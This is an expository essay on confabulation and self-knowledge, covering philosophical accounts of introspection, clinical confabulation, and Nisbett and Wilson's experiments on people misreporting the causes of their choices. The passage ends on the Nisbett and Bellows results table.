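# Confabulation and self-knowledge: what people misreport about their attitudes and reasons

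## Attitudes, reasons and causes: what a false self-report can show

Confabulation is a sincere but ill-grounded, and usually false, account of oneself. Neurologists first used the word for patients with failing memories. Psychologists and philosophers now also apply it to healthy people whose explanations of their own choices and opinions don't match how those choices and opinions came about. In philosophy, self-knowledge means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since at least Descartes have thought that this knowledge differs markedly from knowledge of the external world, including other people's minds. Confabulation seems to be evidence against this view, but how strong the evidence is depends on what exactly the confabulating person has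 got wrong.

### A voter and her bill

Suppose a voter tells a canvasser that she favours a bill to merge her county's two water boards because it cuts costs. She has made two reports. The first, that she favours the bill, is an attitude report, a person's statement of what they believe, want, prefer or intend. The second, that she favours it because it cuts costs, is a reason report, a statement of why a person holds an attitude or made a choice.

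"Attitude" here means propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a content that a sentence can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P the proposition. The voter believes that the merger will save money, her neighbour doubts that it will, and a manager at one of the boards fears that it will, because the saving would come from cutting his job. These are three different attitudes to the same proposition. "Favours the bill" has no that-clause, and philosophers dispute whether every phrase of this sort contains a hidden one, as the same encyclopedia's *Propositional Attitude Reports* notes of "Jack fears Jill". In the voter's case, the phrase can safely be read as wanting that the bill become law.

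A person can want something while she is asleep. Philosophers call such an attitude standing, or dispositional, and contrast it with an occurrent one, which is at the front of the mind now. Similarly, a runner in bed can be someone who runs a six-minute mile, provided she would do it under some conditions, and a man can find plaid ties hideous for years but think about them only twice. On one common picture, a standing belief is a representation in memory, which becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves it for use. Stricter dispositionalists hold that the belief is the pattern of things the person is prone to do, think and feel, so a passing thought is at most a sign of it.

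Either way, the voter's thought on the doorstep, "good, that will save money", may or may not express a settled preference. If a standing attitude consists even partly in dispositions, no single thought is enough to constitute one. She would also have to be inclined, for example, to vote for the bill and to feel let down if it failed.

Her remark to the canvasser therefore leaves three questions open: whether she favours the bill, whether cost was her reason, and what caused her to favour it. Philosophers use "her reason" here to mean her motivating reason, the consideration in light of which she favours the bill. Causes are a wider class that includes anything that helped bring the attitude about, such as the leaflet she happened to read first, her party's endorsement, or a liking for the councillor who proposed the merger. These can be causes even if she didn't count any of them in the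 bill's favour.

*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti 2017) distinguishes several ways of going wrong by imagining shoppers who all explain the same purchase in the same words. The same distinctions apply to the voter. Suppose she favours the bill because she expects it to save money, but the leaflet's figures were wrong and the merger will save nothing. She is then right about her attitude and her reason, but wrong about what merging the water boards will save. Suppose instead that she took up the bill because she heard that her party had, and thought of the savings only when the canvasser asked. She is then right about her attitude but wrong about her reason, even if the merger will save a lot of money, because a consideration can be true, and a good one, without having moved her. She may also have heard "why?" as an invitation to defend the bill. In that case her answer is a justification,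 good or bad, and not a claim about how she formed her opinion.

A person can be right about her reason for supporting a merger and still not know one of the causes of her support. Suppose she read a leaflet with the savings on the front and the job losses on the back, and would have opposed the merger if the pages had been reversed. Her reason was still cost. Philosophers disagree about how far naming the wrong cause amounts to not knowing one's reason, but the two mistakes can at least be described separately.

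A mistake about the attitude itself is a different kind of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate in fact trusts her mother, so her sincere statement "I distrust my mother" is false. The voter would be in Kate's position if everyone around her took her for a supporter of the merger, she came to believe it too, and she felt only relief when the bill failed. She would then not support the merger, so neither cost nor anything else could be her reason for supporting it.

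### What philosophers claim for the first person

Kate's case is enough to refute the two strongest claims about self-knowledge: infallibility, that nobody can be wrong about which mental states they are in, and omniscience, that being in a mental state is enough for knowing that one is in it. Few if any contemporary philosophers hold either about all mental states. Most hold the more modest view that people have privileged and peculiar access to their mental states, a distinction Alex Byrne draws in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). Access is privileged if people's beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. It is peculiar if they know their own states in a way that they cannot use to know anyone else's.

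Knowing your own attitudes better than other people do doesn't entail knowing them by a special method, nor does the reverse hold. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle attributed the first person's advantage to the fact that each of us is always there to observe our own behaviour. On that view, the voter may know her opinions better than her sister does because she was present for every conversation she ever had about the merger, but she and her sister rely on the same sort of evidence. As an example of a special method that doesn't guarantee better knowledge, Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, imagines a clairvoyant to whom the winners of horse races simply occur. This method needs no evidence, but it could still be wrong most of the time.

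Byrne also stresses that privileged access is comparative. A novice astronomer who mistakes the pole star for Venus may be poor at knowing whether he is seeing a planet, but even worse at knowing whether the person at the next telescope is seeing one. Similarly, a voter who was wrong about her own opinions one time in five could have privileged access to them if her friends were wrong about them more often. Refuting the claim that people have privileged access therefore requires comparing their errors about themselves with the errors other people make about them.

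The usual name for a peculiar method is introspection. Byrne uses the word for any unaided means by which people know their present mental states, even if they know other people's mental states by the same means. Most writers use it more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three minimal conditions: the process yields judgements about the mind and not, at least directly, about the outside world; it does so only for one's own mind; and it covers only what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Many philosophers add that it must be direct, or that it must detect a state that already existed. In discussions of confabulation, the relevant sense is a way of knowing one's own mental states that is unavailable to others and does not rest on observing one's behaviour.

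The time limit on introspection matters especially for reason reports. If the voter made up her mind last spring, she cannot, in the strict sense, introspect today what moved her then. She has to remember or reconstruct it. But she wants the bill to pass now, so that desire is at least a candidate for introspection.

Introspection of an attitude may involve looking outward, according to an influential proposal from Gareth Evans. To say whether she believes that the merger will save money, the voter thinks about pumping stations and payrolls, just as she would if asked whether the merger will save money. Byrne treats the step as an inference from "p" to "I believe that p". This is a bad argument, since the fact that something is so is no evidence that a given person believes it. But nobody can infer from a premise without believing it, so the conclusion is true whenever someone draws it. The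 same inference about anyone else would often give a false conclusion, and Byrne uses this difference to explain both the privilege and the peculiarity of self-knowledge.

Some critics doubt that the procedure extends from beliefs to desires, and the voter's favouring a bill is closer to a desire. Others, following Nishi Shah and David Velleman, point out that thinking the question over may give the voter a new opinion, when the canvasser had asked about the old one. The blog post *Authoring choices and constructing the self* describes a related disagreement. The philosopher Richard Moran holds that giving what one takes to be one's best reasons is part of a distinctively first-personal self-knowledge, because it makes one the author of the attitude. The psychologist Timothy Wilson holds that giving reasons often damages self-knowledge, and that the attitude may shift after the person explains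 it.

The rival view is self-interpretation, on which people work out their own mental states from behaviour, situation, feelings and inner speech, much as they work out another person's. In Krista Lawlor's example, a woman named Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" go through her mind. She cannot tell from the words alone whether she wants a second child or is daydreaming. She imagines a newborn in her arms, notices that the thought makes her happy, and concludes that she wants one. Katherine has evidence that no observer has, since only she hears her inner speech, but she still infers her desire from it. Peter Carruthers's theory is the most ambitious of this kind, and holds that people know all their beliefs and desires by interpretation.

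### Confabulation in the clinic and outside it

Hirstein, in his *Introduction* to a volume on confabulation, traces the technical term to the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke. In the early 1900s they applied it to the false memory reports of patients with an amnesia later named after Korsakoff. For example, a former office worker who retired twenty years ago is asked what he did yesterday, and he replies that he was at the office doing the year-end inventory. Bortolotti describes a patient, Henry, whose frontal damage has impaired his memory. Henry fills the gap with a plausible answer, saying that he has been married for four months when he has been married for thirty years. When asked how he then has four children, he defends his answer by saying, falsely, that they are adopted.

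Over the twentieth century, the term "confabulation" spread to patients with no obvious memory disorder. People who deny that an arm is paralysed will say that it does not move because their arthritis is bothering them or because they are tired of the doctor's commands. Patients with Anton's syndrome are at least partly blind but insist that they can see. A patient whose arm moves because an experimenter is stimulating her cortex may say that she felt like stretching it. Hirstein argues that confabulation requires two failures: a perceptual or memory system breaks down, and so do the executive processes that would normally check its output. He cites amnesic patients with damage only further back in the memory system, who freely admit that they cannot remember.

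On Hirstein's definition, a person confabulates when she makes a claim that she believes confidently, although her thought is ill-grounded and she does not know this but should. She is not lying, because she believes what she says. Her bad grounds also distinguish her from someone who is honestly mistaken, such as a traveller who reads last year's timetable carefully and names the wrong train. Defining confabulation as "a false claim without intent to deceive" would include every honest mistake and exclude the Korsakoff patient who gets the day of the week right after four wrong answers in a row. Bortolotti agrees that confabulations are usually but not necessarily false, since a confabulator may hit on the truth by accident.

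Everyday confabulation, as Bortolotti defines it, requires that a person not know some key causes of her attitude or choice and make an ill-grounded claim about those causes. In her example, a company director hires Tim over Arya and cites his confidence and experience. Arya performed as well and had as much experience, but the director chose Tim because of an implicit bias. The director's explanation leads her to further false beliefs, for instance that Arya was less confident than Tim. The voter who follows her party and cites the savings is in the same position, except that her further belief about the bill may be true.

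The same word is used in all these cases, but the mistakes need not have the same cause. For the patient, "She should know" means that her checking processes would have caught the claim if they had been working. The director and the voter may have no such fault. Bortolotti attributes their mistakes to information that they lack or will not use, and they do not know that they lack it. The voter may never have learned that the order of a leaflet sways its readers. She may know that party loyalty sways people but deny that it sways her. Or she may have heard the true explanation and dismissed it as too silly.

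### From false reasons to unknown attitudes

One argument from these cases is that people sometimes misreport their reasons and cannot tell that they do, so they have no direct access to their attitudes. This argument has unstated steps. Bortolotti cites Lawlor, Carruthers and Robin Scaife as drawing similar conclusions. Scaife argues that ill-grounded explanations are so common, and so hard to tell from well-grounded ones, that the reliability of self-knowledge is in real doubt.

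1. People sometimes give sincere reason reports that are false.
2. They cannot tell these from their true reason reports.
3. So they have no direct access to their reasons, and work them out even when they get them right.
4. What holds for reasons holds for attitudes.
5. So people have no direct access to their attitudes.

Step 1 requires cases in which an experimenter knows what moved the person and can rule out the innocent explanations, that she was wrong only about water boards or was defending the bill rather than explaining herself. Step 2 requires more than a fluent and confident answer, because people might sound equally sure of true and false reports and still be able to tell them apart if pressed. Step 3 draws a conclusion about true reports from false ones. A method that only the person herself can use can still fail quite often, so this step depends on showing that true reports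 come from the same guesswork as false ones. Evidence that strangers guess a person's reasons as accurately as she reports them would help.

Step 4 extends the argument from why the voter favours the bill to whether she favours it. The psychologists behind the most famous evidence, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, did not go that far. They reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among identical stockings credited their choice to quality, and they denied that people have access to the causes of their attitudes. But they wrote that people can know the attitudes themselves with "near certainty". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nisbett was more sympathetic to doubt on this point in a book he published with Lee Ross three years later. Bortolotti holds that people who confabulate about a choice still know what they chose, whereas Carruthers holds that people can be wrong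 about their own beliefs and desires too. Cases like the director's cannot settle this disagreement, because the director is certain, and correct, about wanting to hire Tim. Evidence for step 4 would have to show people making Kate's mistake of sincerely reporting an attitude that they do not have.

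## Nisbett and Wilson's stockings and their other experiments

An experimenter can identify one cause of people's choices by giving different people slightly different versions of the same situation and comparing what they choose. If she then asks them why they chose as they did, she can check their answers against a cause she already knows. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, did this in a series of small studies and discussed the results alongside earlier experiments by other psychologists. They concluded that people may have little or no direct introspective access to the "higher order" processes by which they judge, choose and solve problems.

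Several psychologists had already claimed this, but based on research into memory and perception. George Miller's example was someone who can give her mother's maiden name at once but cannot say how she came up with it, except that it just came to her. Nisbett and Wilson thought that extending the claim to choices and judgements was a large step, because people answer questions about those quite differently. Someone asked why she took a job or likes a friend will usually have a fluent explanation. Anyone who denies that she has access to the process needs to say where that explanation comes from.

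### Four identical pairs

The stocking study took place in a shop and was presented as a consumer survey. Interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or "were dealing with a madman".

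Another 378 passers-by judged four nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right, though Nisbett and Wilson give no ratio. The nightgowns differed, so a shopper who praised the fabric of her choice might have been describing a real difference. The stockings were identical, which makes them the clearer case despite the much smaller sample.

Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to manipulate the smell of the garments. They don't say whether the scents were too faint to notice or made no difference. They guess that position mattered because people brought along the habit of shopping around, and so held off from choosing the garments they saw first, on the left. The report is thin for such a famous result, with no count for each pair, no significance test and no list of the explanations that people gave. The paper mentions knit, sheerness and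 weave only later, as features that seem like plausible reasons for liking stockings.

Later research supports the general idea that position sways choice. *Position biases in sequential location selection* reports that people picking from equivalent options, such as packs of the same product on a supermarket shelf, often favour particular places. But the favoured place isn't always on the right. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) showed people two consumer items in quick succession and found that they were more likely to choose the first. If shoppers look along a table from left to right, that would predict the opposite of the stocking result. *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* reports that when people chose among three good faces or three good paintings side by side, 26 choices went to the left, 44 to the middle and 27 to the right. The preference for the middle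 disappeared when the faces or paintings were bad. In *Arbitrary numbers counter fair decisions*, however, the mostly right-handed participants favoured the right-hand slot when they distributed cards.

*Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* notes that people favor items at the edge in some studies and avoid them in others. It cites the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel's suggestion that the direction depends on the kind of choice, for instance on whether another person's decision affects the payoff. None of these experiments repeats the stocking survey, since the items and layouts differ. They make it credible that position influenced some of the shoppers, but they give no reason to expect people to choose the rightmost item in general.

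The survey also doesn't show which shoppers were influenced by position. About a quarter would have picked the rightmost pair even if position had no effect, so some of the people who denied its influence may have been right. But if position influenced anyone, some of the denials were false, because almost all the shoppers denied being influenced.

### Influences that people missed

In a study of word association, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs, eight of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the cues doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost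 never mentioned the pairs in their explanations. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

At those rates, about half of the students who gave a target answer after its cue would have given it anyway, so a student who credited his mother's laundry may have been right. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who claimed an influence by their estimate of the number the cue had influenced, and the results ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the cue had probably influenced, so even the students who said yes seem to have been guessing.

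In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report in full their study of how students judged a warm or cold teacher. They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a pronounced accent. Half saw him play a friendly teacher who found class discussion stimulating. The other half saw him play a cold one who gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale, the students' average liking for him was 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most of the warm group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. The warm group was split about evenly on his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

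The experimenters asked 34 of the students whether their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings, and a majority said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said all three had lowered their liking. They seem to have reversed cause and effect, since the experimenters had varied his coldness. One young woman insisted, rather crossly, that she had judged his appearance before he began talking.

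To check whether the instructor had smiled more when he was playing the friendly part, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 more students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. This test could not show whether he had softened his accent, or rule out that his looks were unattractive to begin with, in which case the students who blamed them were partly right. Nisbett and Wilson concede this, but reply that the students who saw the warm version would then have been wrong to think that his looks had made no difference. But not all of those students thought so. *Telling More Than We Can Know* says they denied that his attributes had influenced their liking, whereas the full report shows them split about evenly on his mannerisms and accent between "raised", "lowered" and "no effect".

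Later research supports the halo effect itself, in which one impression of a person influences other impressions of them. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* calls the effect robust and widespread, and cites evidence from 11 world regions that people judge attractive faces to be more intelligent and trustworthy. These findings make the 1977 result more believable but don't replicate it, because they concern how looks affect judgments of character, and the 1977 experiment tested the reverse. They also don't show whether people notice the effect in themselves.

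Nisbett and Wilson also reported interviews from an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, in which students took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a placebo that they were told would cause palpitations and trembling, which are common effects of electric shock. These students accepted four times as much current, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. When the interviewer asked why they had taken so much, a typical answer was that the student used to build radios and had maybe got used to electric shock. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. The others, on hearing the hypothesis, typically found it very interesting and thought that many people probably reasoned that way, but that they themselves had not.

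The pill experiment depends on the experimenters' own theory about what the students were thinking, and that theory could be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson answer that whatever the students were thinking, the story about the pill made the difference, and the students didn't mention it. Another weakness of the older research, which Nisbett and Wilson tried to avoid in their own studies, is that people may have motives for denying an influence. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help a person in distress when others are present, and persistently deny that the others made a difference. Few people would like to admit that they left someone in trouble because there was a crowd.

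Such motives are less of a worry in an experiment the psychologist Norman Maier reported in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The room was full of poles, pliers, clamps and extension cords. People quickly found three solutions, such as lengthening one of the cords, and each time Maier asked for a different one. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he walked past a cord and casually set it in motion. They typically then tied a weight to one cord within 45 seconds, set it swinging like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

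Maier then asked how they had got the idea. Some said, "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Before giving some subjects the real hint, Maier also twirled a weight on a cord, a cue he had found to be no help. All of these subjects said that the twirling weight had helped and that the moving cord had played no part. The twirling weight looks more like the solution than a swaying cord does, so people may have chosen whichever cue seemed the likelier source of the idea. If so, those who named the real hint could have done the same, rather than remembering how they solved the problem.

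### Influences that people imagined

People also credited influences that had almost no effect. In one study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some read the whole extract. For others, Nisbett and Wilson cut a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby's looks, or both. The cuts changed the average emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But 86% of the students who had read about the crib said that the passage had increased the impact. Two thirds of those who had read about the baby's looks thought that this passage had changed the impact, mostly by increasing it.

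A passage can leave the average unchanged by moving some readers one way and others the opposite way. That cannot explain the crib result, because nearly all the readers reported a change in the same direction. Readers who had never seen the passages predicted nearly the same effects that the other readers reported.

In another study, 90 students watched a documentary about poor Jews in large cities. During some showings, the experimenters ran a power saw in the hall outside, and during others they left the projector slightly out of focus. Neither lowered the students' ratings of the film. Afterwards the experimenter apologised for the conditions and asked the students whether the noise or poor focus had influenced their ratings. Of those who had heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those who had watched the blurred film said the same of the focus,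 and Nisbett and Wilson count the answers about focus as the only reasonably accurate reports in their own studies.

They also asked 75 male students to predict how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some read an assurance that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The assurance did not affect the predictions, but a majority thought it had, and more than 80% of that majority thought it had made them willing to take more shock.

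Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some of these answers may reflect what people thought the experimenter wanted to hear. The risk seems greatest in the film study, where the experimenter had just apologised for the noise. A wish to please cannot explain the answers about the stockings, because the interviewers practically offered people the correct answer and they rejected it. But Nisbett and Wilson note that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A shopper who half suspected that she had simply taken the last pair would have had a reason not to tell an interviewer who had asked her to judge quality.

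Nisbett and Wilson also admit that, in several of the studies, the factors that had an effect multiplied the rate of a response by between two and four, so they were often perhaps necessary for the response but not sufficient. People could then have been correct in saying that something else mattered more. "Ocean-moon" might tip a student towards Tide only because his mother used it and the name was already familiar. This defends the explanations people volunteered better than it defends their answers to the direct question, since a shopper who denies that position had any effect is wrong even if the effect was small.

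The studies cannot show how common such mistakes are. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They add that they picked badly, since most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant mattered. Their intuitions about what influences people were therefore no better than their subjects' reports. That makes the selection less suspicious, but tasks chosen to produce error are still not a fair sample of people's everyday explanations.

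### Causal theories

Nisbett and Wilson explain both sorts of mistake in the same way. When a person explains why she responded as she did, she considers the possible causes that come to mind and reports the one that seems most likely to produce a response like hers. She doesn't consult a memory of the process. Her judgement rests on a causal theory, a prior belief about what usually causes that kind of response. She would judge in much the same way if she were explaining someone else's response.

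A causal theory may be an explicit cultural rule ("drivers stop because the light is changing") or an unspoken assumption ("people are pleased when someone brings them flowers"). It may also come from experience, as when a golfer notices that he is grouchy whenever he fails to break 100. When people have no theory ready, they can make one up from associations. For example, a messy crib and a dead child are both distressing, so the description of the crib seems likely to have added to a reader's distress.

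Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On their account, he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, come up with an obvious answer, and quickly checked that his six worst enemies were not in the room. He uses private information only in the check, since a stranger wouldn't know who his enemies are. But he doesn't observe the guests causing his enjoyment any more than a stranger would.

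This theory allows people to be right quite often. They will be right when the true cause is salient and plausible and has few plausible competitors. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will dislike the stranger and correctly say why. People's causal theories can also be true in general but give the wrong answer in a particular case. Worry does keep people awake, for example, but it may not be what kept a particular person awake last night.

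Nisbett and Wilson expect people to misidentify a cause when it is hard to notice or seems too odd to be a cause. One group of such causes, which they credit to Amos Tversky, is the "mechanics of judgment". It includes the order and position of the things a person is comparing, so the voter whose opinion depended on which side of a leaflet came first would be an example. People should also overlook things that did not happen, such as a friendly remark that an acquaintance never made, and small causes of large effects. Insomniacs whom Nisbett had interviewed blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular bedtimes. As time passes, people forget the details of the occasion, so their explanations should become more stereotyped.

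Nisbett and Wilson suggest that this guesswork feels like introspection because people feel sure of a cause when it is salient and highly plausible and few other causes seem likely, whether or not it had any effect. In everyday life, people seldom find out that they are wrong. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some source of it, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can say that he was exhausted.

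So a correct report of one's reasons is not enough to show introspection. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, with some accuracy, how much weight they give to different test scores or financial indicators. But their teachers taught them what weights to give, so they could have said the same before they saw any cases. Nisbett and Wilson therefore want researchers to compare a stockbroker's report of his own weights with, for example, his guess about the weights the stockbroker next door uses. If the guess predicts his own choices as well as the report does, the report is no evidence that he has special access to his own reasoning.

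Nisbett and Wilson's evidence for their theory comes partly from people who only read descriptions of the experiments. In the word study, these readers' guesses about which cues would work resembled the students' reports, and both were slightly worse than chance at identifying the cues that had worked. Subjects' and observers' answers also matched in an experiment on judging a job applicant. But most of the 1977 results concern false reports, so they support the claim that people sometimes fall back on a causal theory. They don't by themselves establish that people do so even when their reports are correct, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. For example, a driver and his passenger may agree that he stopped because the light changed, although the driver remembers deciding to stop and the passenger infers it.

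### Process and content

If people cannot observe why they judge as they do, we might expect them to doubt their explanations more. Nisbett and Wilson think they are not more doubtful because they mistake one kind of self-knowledge for another. They use "process" for the operations that produce a judgement or choice, and "content" for a large store of private facts about a person: her history, what she is attending to, her current sensations, and her emotions, evaluations and plans. They grant that almost all psychologists and philosophers would say she knows her emotions, evaluations and plans much better than any observer does.

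Content includes the intermediate results of thinking, which people can easily mistake for the thinking itself. Maier's professor probably had an image of monkeys, and it may have helped him, but Nisbett and Wilson deny that having the image was the process by which he solved the problem. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but this didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

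Nisbett and Wilson concede that private facts can make a person better than an observer at explaining her own behaviour. She may know that she has always loathed strangers who slap her on the back, or that she "was or was not pursuing a particular intention". Intentions are often reasons. If a woman walks to the shop in order to buy milk, her plan to buy milk is content, and it is also at least a large part of her reason for going. The stocking study is poor evidence about such cases, because nobody had planned to choose the pair on the right. It tests whether people know what influenced a judgement, and that influence need not be part of their plans or purposes.

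Nisbett and Wilson's concession that people know their evaluations and emotions with "near certainty" is hard to reconcile with another part of their paper. There they review experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their descriptions of their feelings did not, and others in which people's opinions changed without their noticing. In one experiment, Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed pictures of snakes to people who feared them, while playing a recording of what was supposedly their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but they did not describe themselves as less frightened. Nisbett and Wilson conclude from such results that people sometimes cannot report even the existence of their evaluations and motives. That conclusion would support the step from unknown reasons to unknown attitudes.

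The experiment doesn't prove that conclusion. People who went closer to the snake may have been just as frightened but more willing to put up with their fear, in which case their reports were accurate. To show that the reports were false, one would need a more trustworthy measure of fear. Distance from the boa constrictor isn't such a measure, because it depends on courage as well as fear.

### Ericsson and Simon on thinking aloud

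K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, then both at Carnegie-Mellon University, objected that the distinction between content and process was undefined. Their paper *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) replaced it with a model of what people can report and when. Whatever a person is attending to sits in short-term memory, which holds only a few items, and she can put it into words while it is there. Some of it passes into long-term memory, and she may retrieve it later with effort and some risk of error. Someone who multiplies 45 by 17 in her head can report that she got 315 for the first part and is now adding the second. But she cannot report how she recalled that 3 and 4 make 7, because recognition and well-practised routines leave no intermediate steps in short-term memory.

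On this model, a person thinking aloud only has to say what she is already attending to. If she is later asked why she did something, she may have to infer the reason because she never attended to it. Ericsson and Simon point out that Nisbett and Wilson's list of private facts contains just the kind of information that short-term memory holds. They conclude that the 1977 failures came from asking people for information they had never had, and do not discredit verbal reports in general.

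Some of their complaints about the questions are stronger than others. One is that too much time passed between the task and the question. This hardly applies to the stocking experiment, where the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people announced a choice, and Nisbett and Wilson say that in most of the research the question came immediately, often within seconds. Another complaint is that the wording let people answer without consulting their memories. In the pill experiment, the interviewer told each student that he had taken more shock than average and asked why he supposed that was, which practically invited him to theorise.

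The most serious complaint is that when an experimenter treats two groups differently, no member of either group can remember why she behaved differently from the other group, because she never compared the two. Similarly, a reader cannot remember how a story would have affected her without a passage that she read. Finding the effect of position on the stocking shoppers requires the same kind of comparison. A shopper could remember every thought she had at the table and still not know that she would have chosen another pair if the row had been in a different order.

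Ericsson and Simon also reinterpret Maier's results. The people who failed to mention his hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step reported the hint. Perhaps the moving cord triggered the idea so quickly that the first group kept no memory of it. That would explain why they left out the hint, but not why others credited a useless decoy. To explain that, Ericsson and Simon have to rely on their model's other claim, that people fill gaps in memory by inference, and here their account is much the same as Nisbett and Wilson's.

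People report their thoughts much more accurately when they do so at the time. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell in which people stated a rule on each trial before placing the card. They departed from the rule they had stated on only 11 of 34,408 trials. This is evidence that people know what they are about to do, but Nisbett and Wilson had already allowed that people know their plans. Ericsson and Simon themselves say that for many activities, people may not have direct access to their motives and reasons, or any access at all.

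Thinking aloud can change how well people perform a task. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students anagrams, picture puzzles, additions of three three-digit numbers, and choices between pairs of gambles. Compared with working in silence, thinking aloud lowered accuracy on the additions by 14 percentage points and raised it on the gambles by 20 points. Ericsson and Simon's theory could account for the drop on the additions, which put a heavy load on short-term memory, but by its criteria thinking aloud should not have affected accuracy on the gambles. People may therefore choose differently when they think aloud than when they choose in silence.

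Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems in silence and describe their thoughts immediately afterwards. These reports contained substantial forgetting or invention in all four tasks, at least when the researchers compared them with what students said while thinking aloud. The students only had to recall what they had thought while solving a problem they had just finished. Someone explaining why she prefers one pair of stockings has to recall her thoughts and also work out which of them, if any, led to her preference.

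## Whether people know their own reasons better than observers do

A correct report may be only a good guess, so Nisbett and Wilson proposed comparing people's reports with the guesses of observers. An experimenter describes the situation to the observers in general terms and asks what would influence someone in it. The person's own report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the observers' guesses. Psychologists had usually counted any correct report as awareness, a definition that Nisbett and Wilson called "misleading and overgenerous".

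This reasoning comes from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who wrote in 1967 that if subjects' reports don't differ from observers' reports, nobody needs to assume that the subjects are drawing on "a fount of privileged knowledge". General knowledge about people was enough for the observers, so it would have been enough for the subjects too, but this doesn't prove that the subjects used nothing else. The test also cannot detect introspection when the observers are nearly always right, because the subjects can hardly do better.

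If the subjects do better, they know something the observers don't, but not necessarily through introspection. A woman who has turned down three flats without a garden can work out that gardens matter to her, and so could a stranger who knew about the flats. So the observer comparison tests privileged access directly but peculiar access only indirectly. Researchers don't need a theory of how introspection works to use the comparison, which is one reason they can apply it to AI models as well as to people.

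### The job applicant

Nisbett and Bellows ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Women read a long file about a woman who had applied to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, including a letter of recommendation and a report of her interview with the director. The experimenters varied five things. Some files described the applicant as attractive, and some gave her superb academic credentials. In some she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and in some she had been in a serious car accident. Some readers expected to meet her, while others expected to meet a different applicant.

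Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant, how intelligent the applicant seemed, and how sympathetic and how flexible the applicant would be with clients. The reader then said how much each fact had raised or lowered each rating. The observers, who never saw a file, answered short hypothetical questions, such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would influence their liking for that person.

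Nisbett and Bellows expected the readers to report accurately what influenced their judgements of intelligence, because everyone in their culture knows that academic credentials are supposed to be a sign of it. They expected errors about the other three judgements, since they had picked facts that affect those judgements in surprising ways. For example, earlier research had found that people judge someone more favourably if they expect to meet her.

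The experimenters measured the true effect of a fact by comparing the average rating from readers whose files included it with the average from readers whose files did not. They then calculated the correlation between these effects and the average reports. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and a correlation near 0 would mean that the reports did not help predict the effects.

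| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

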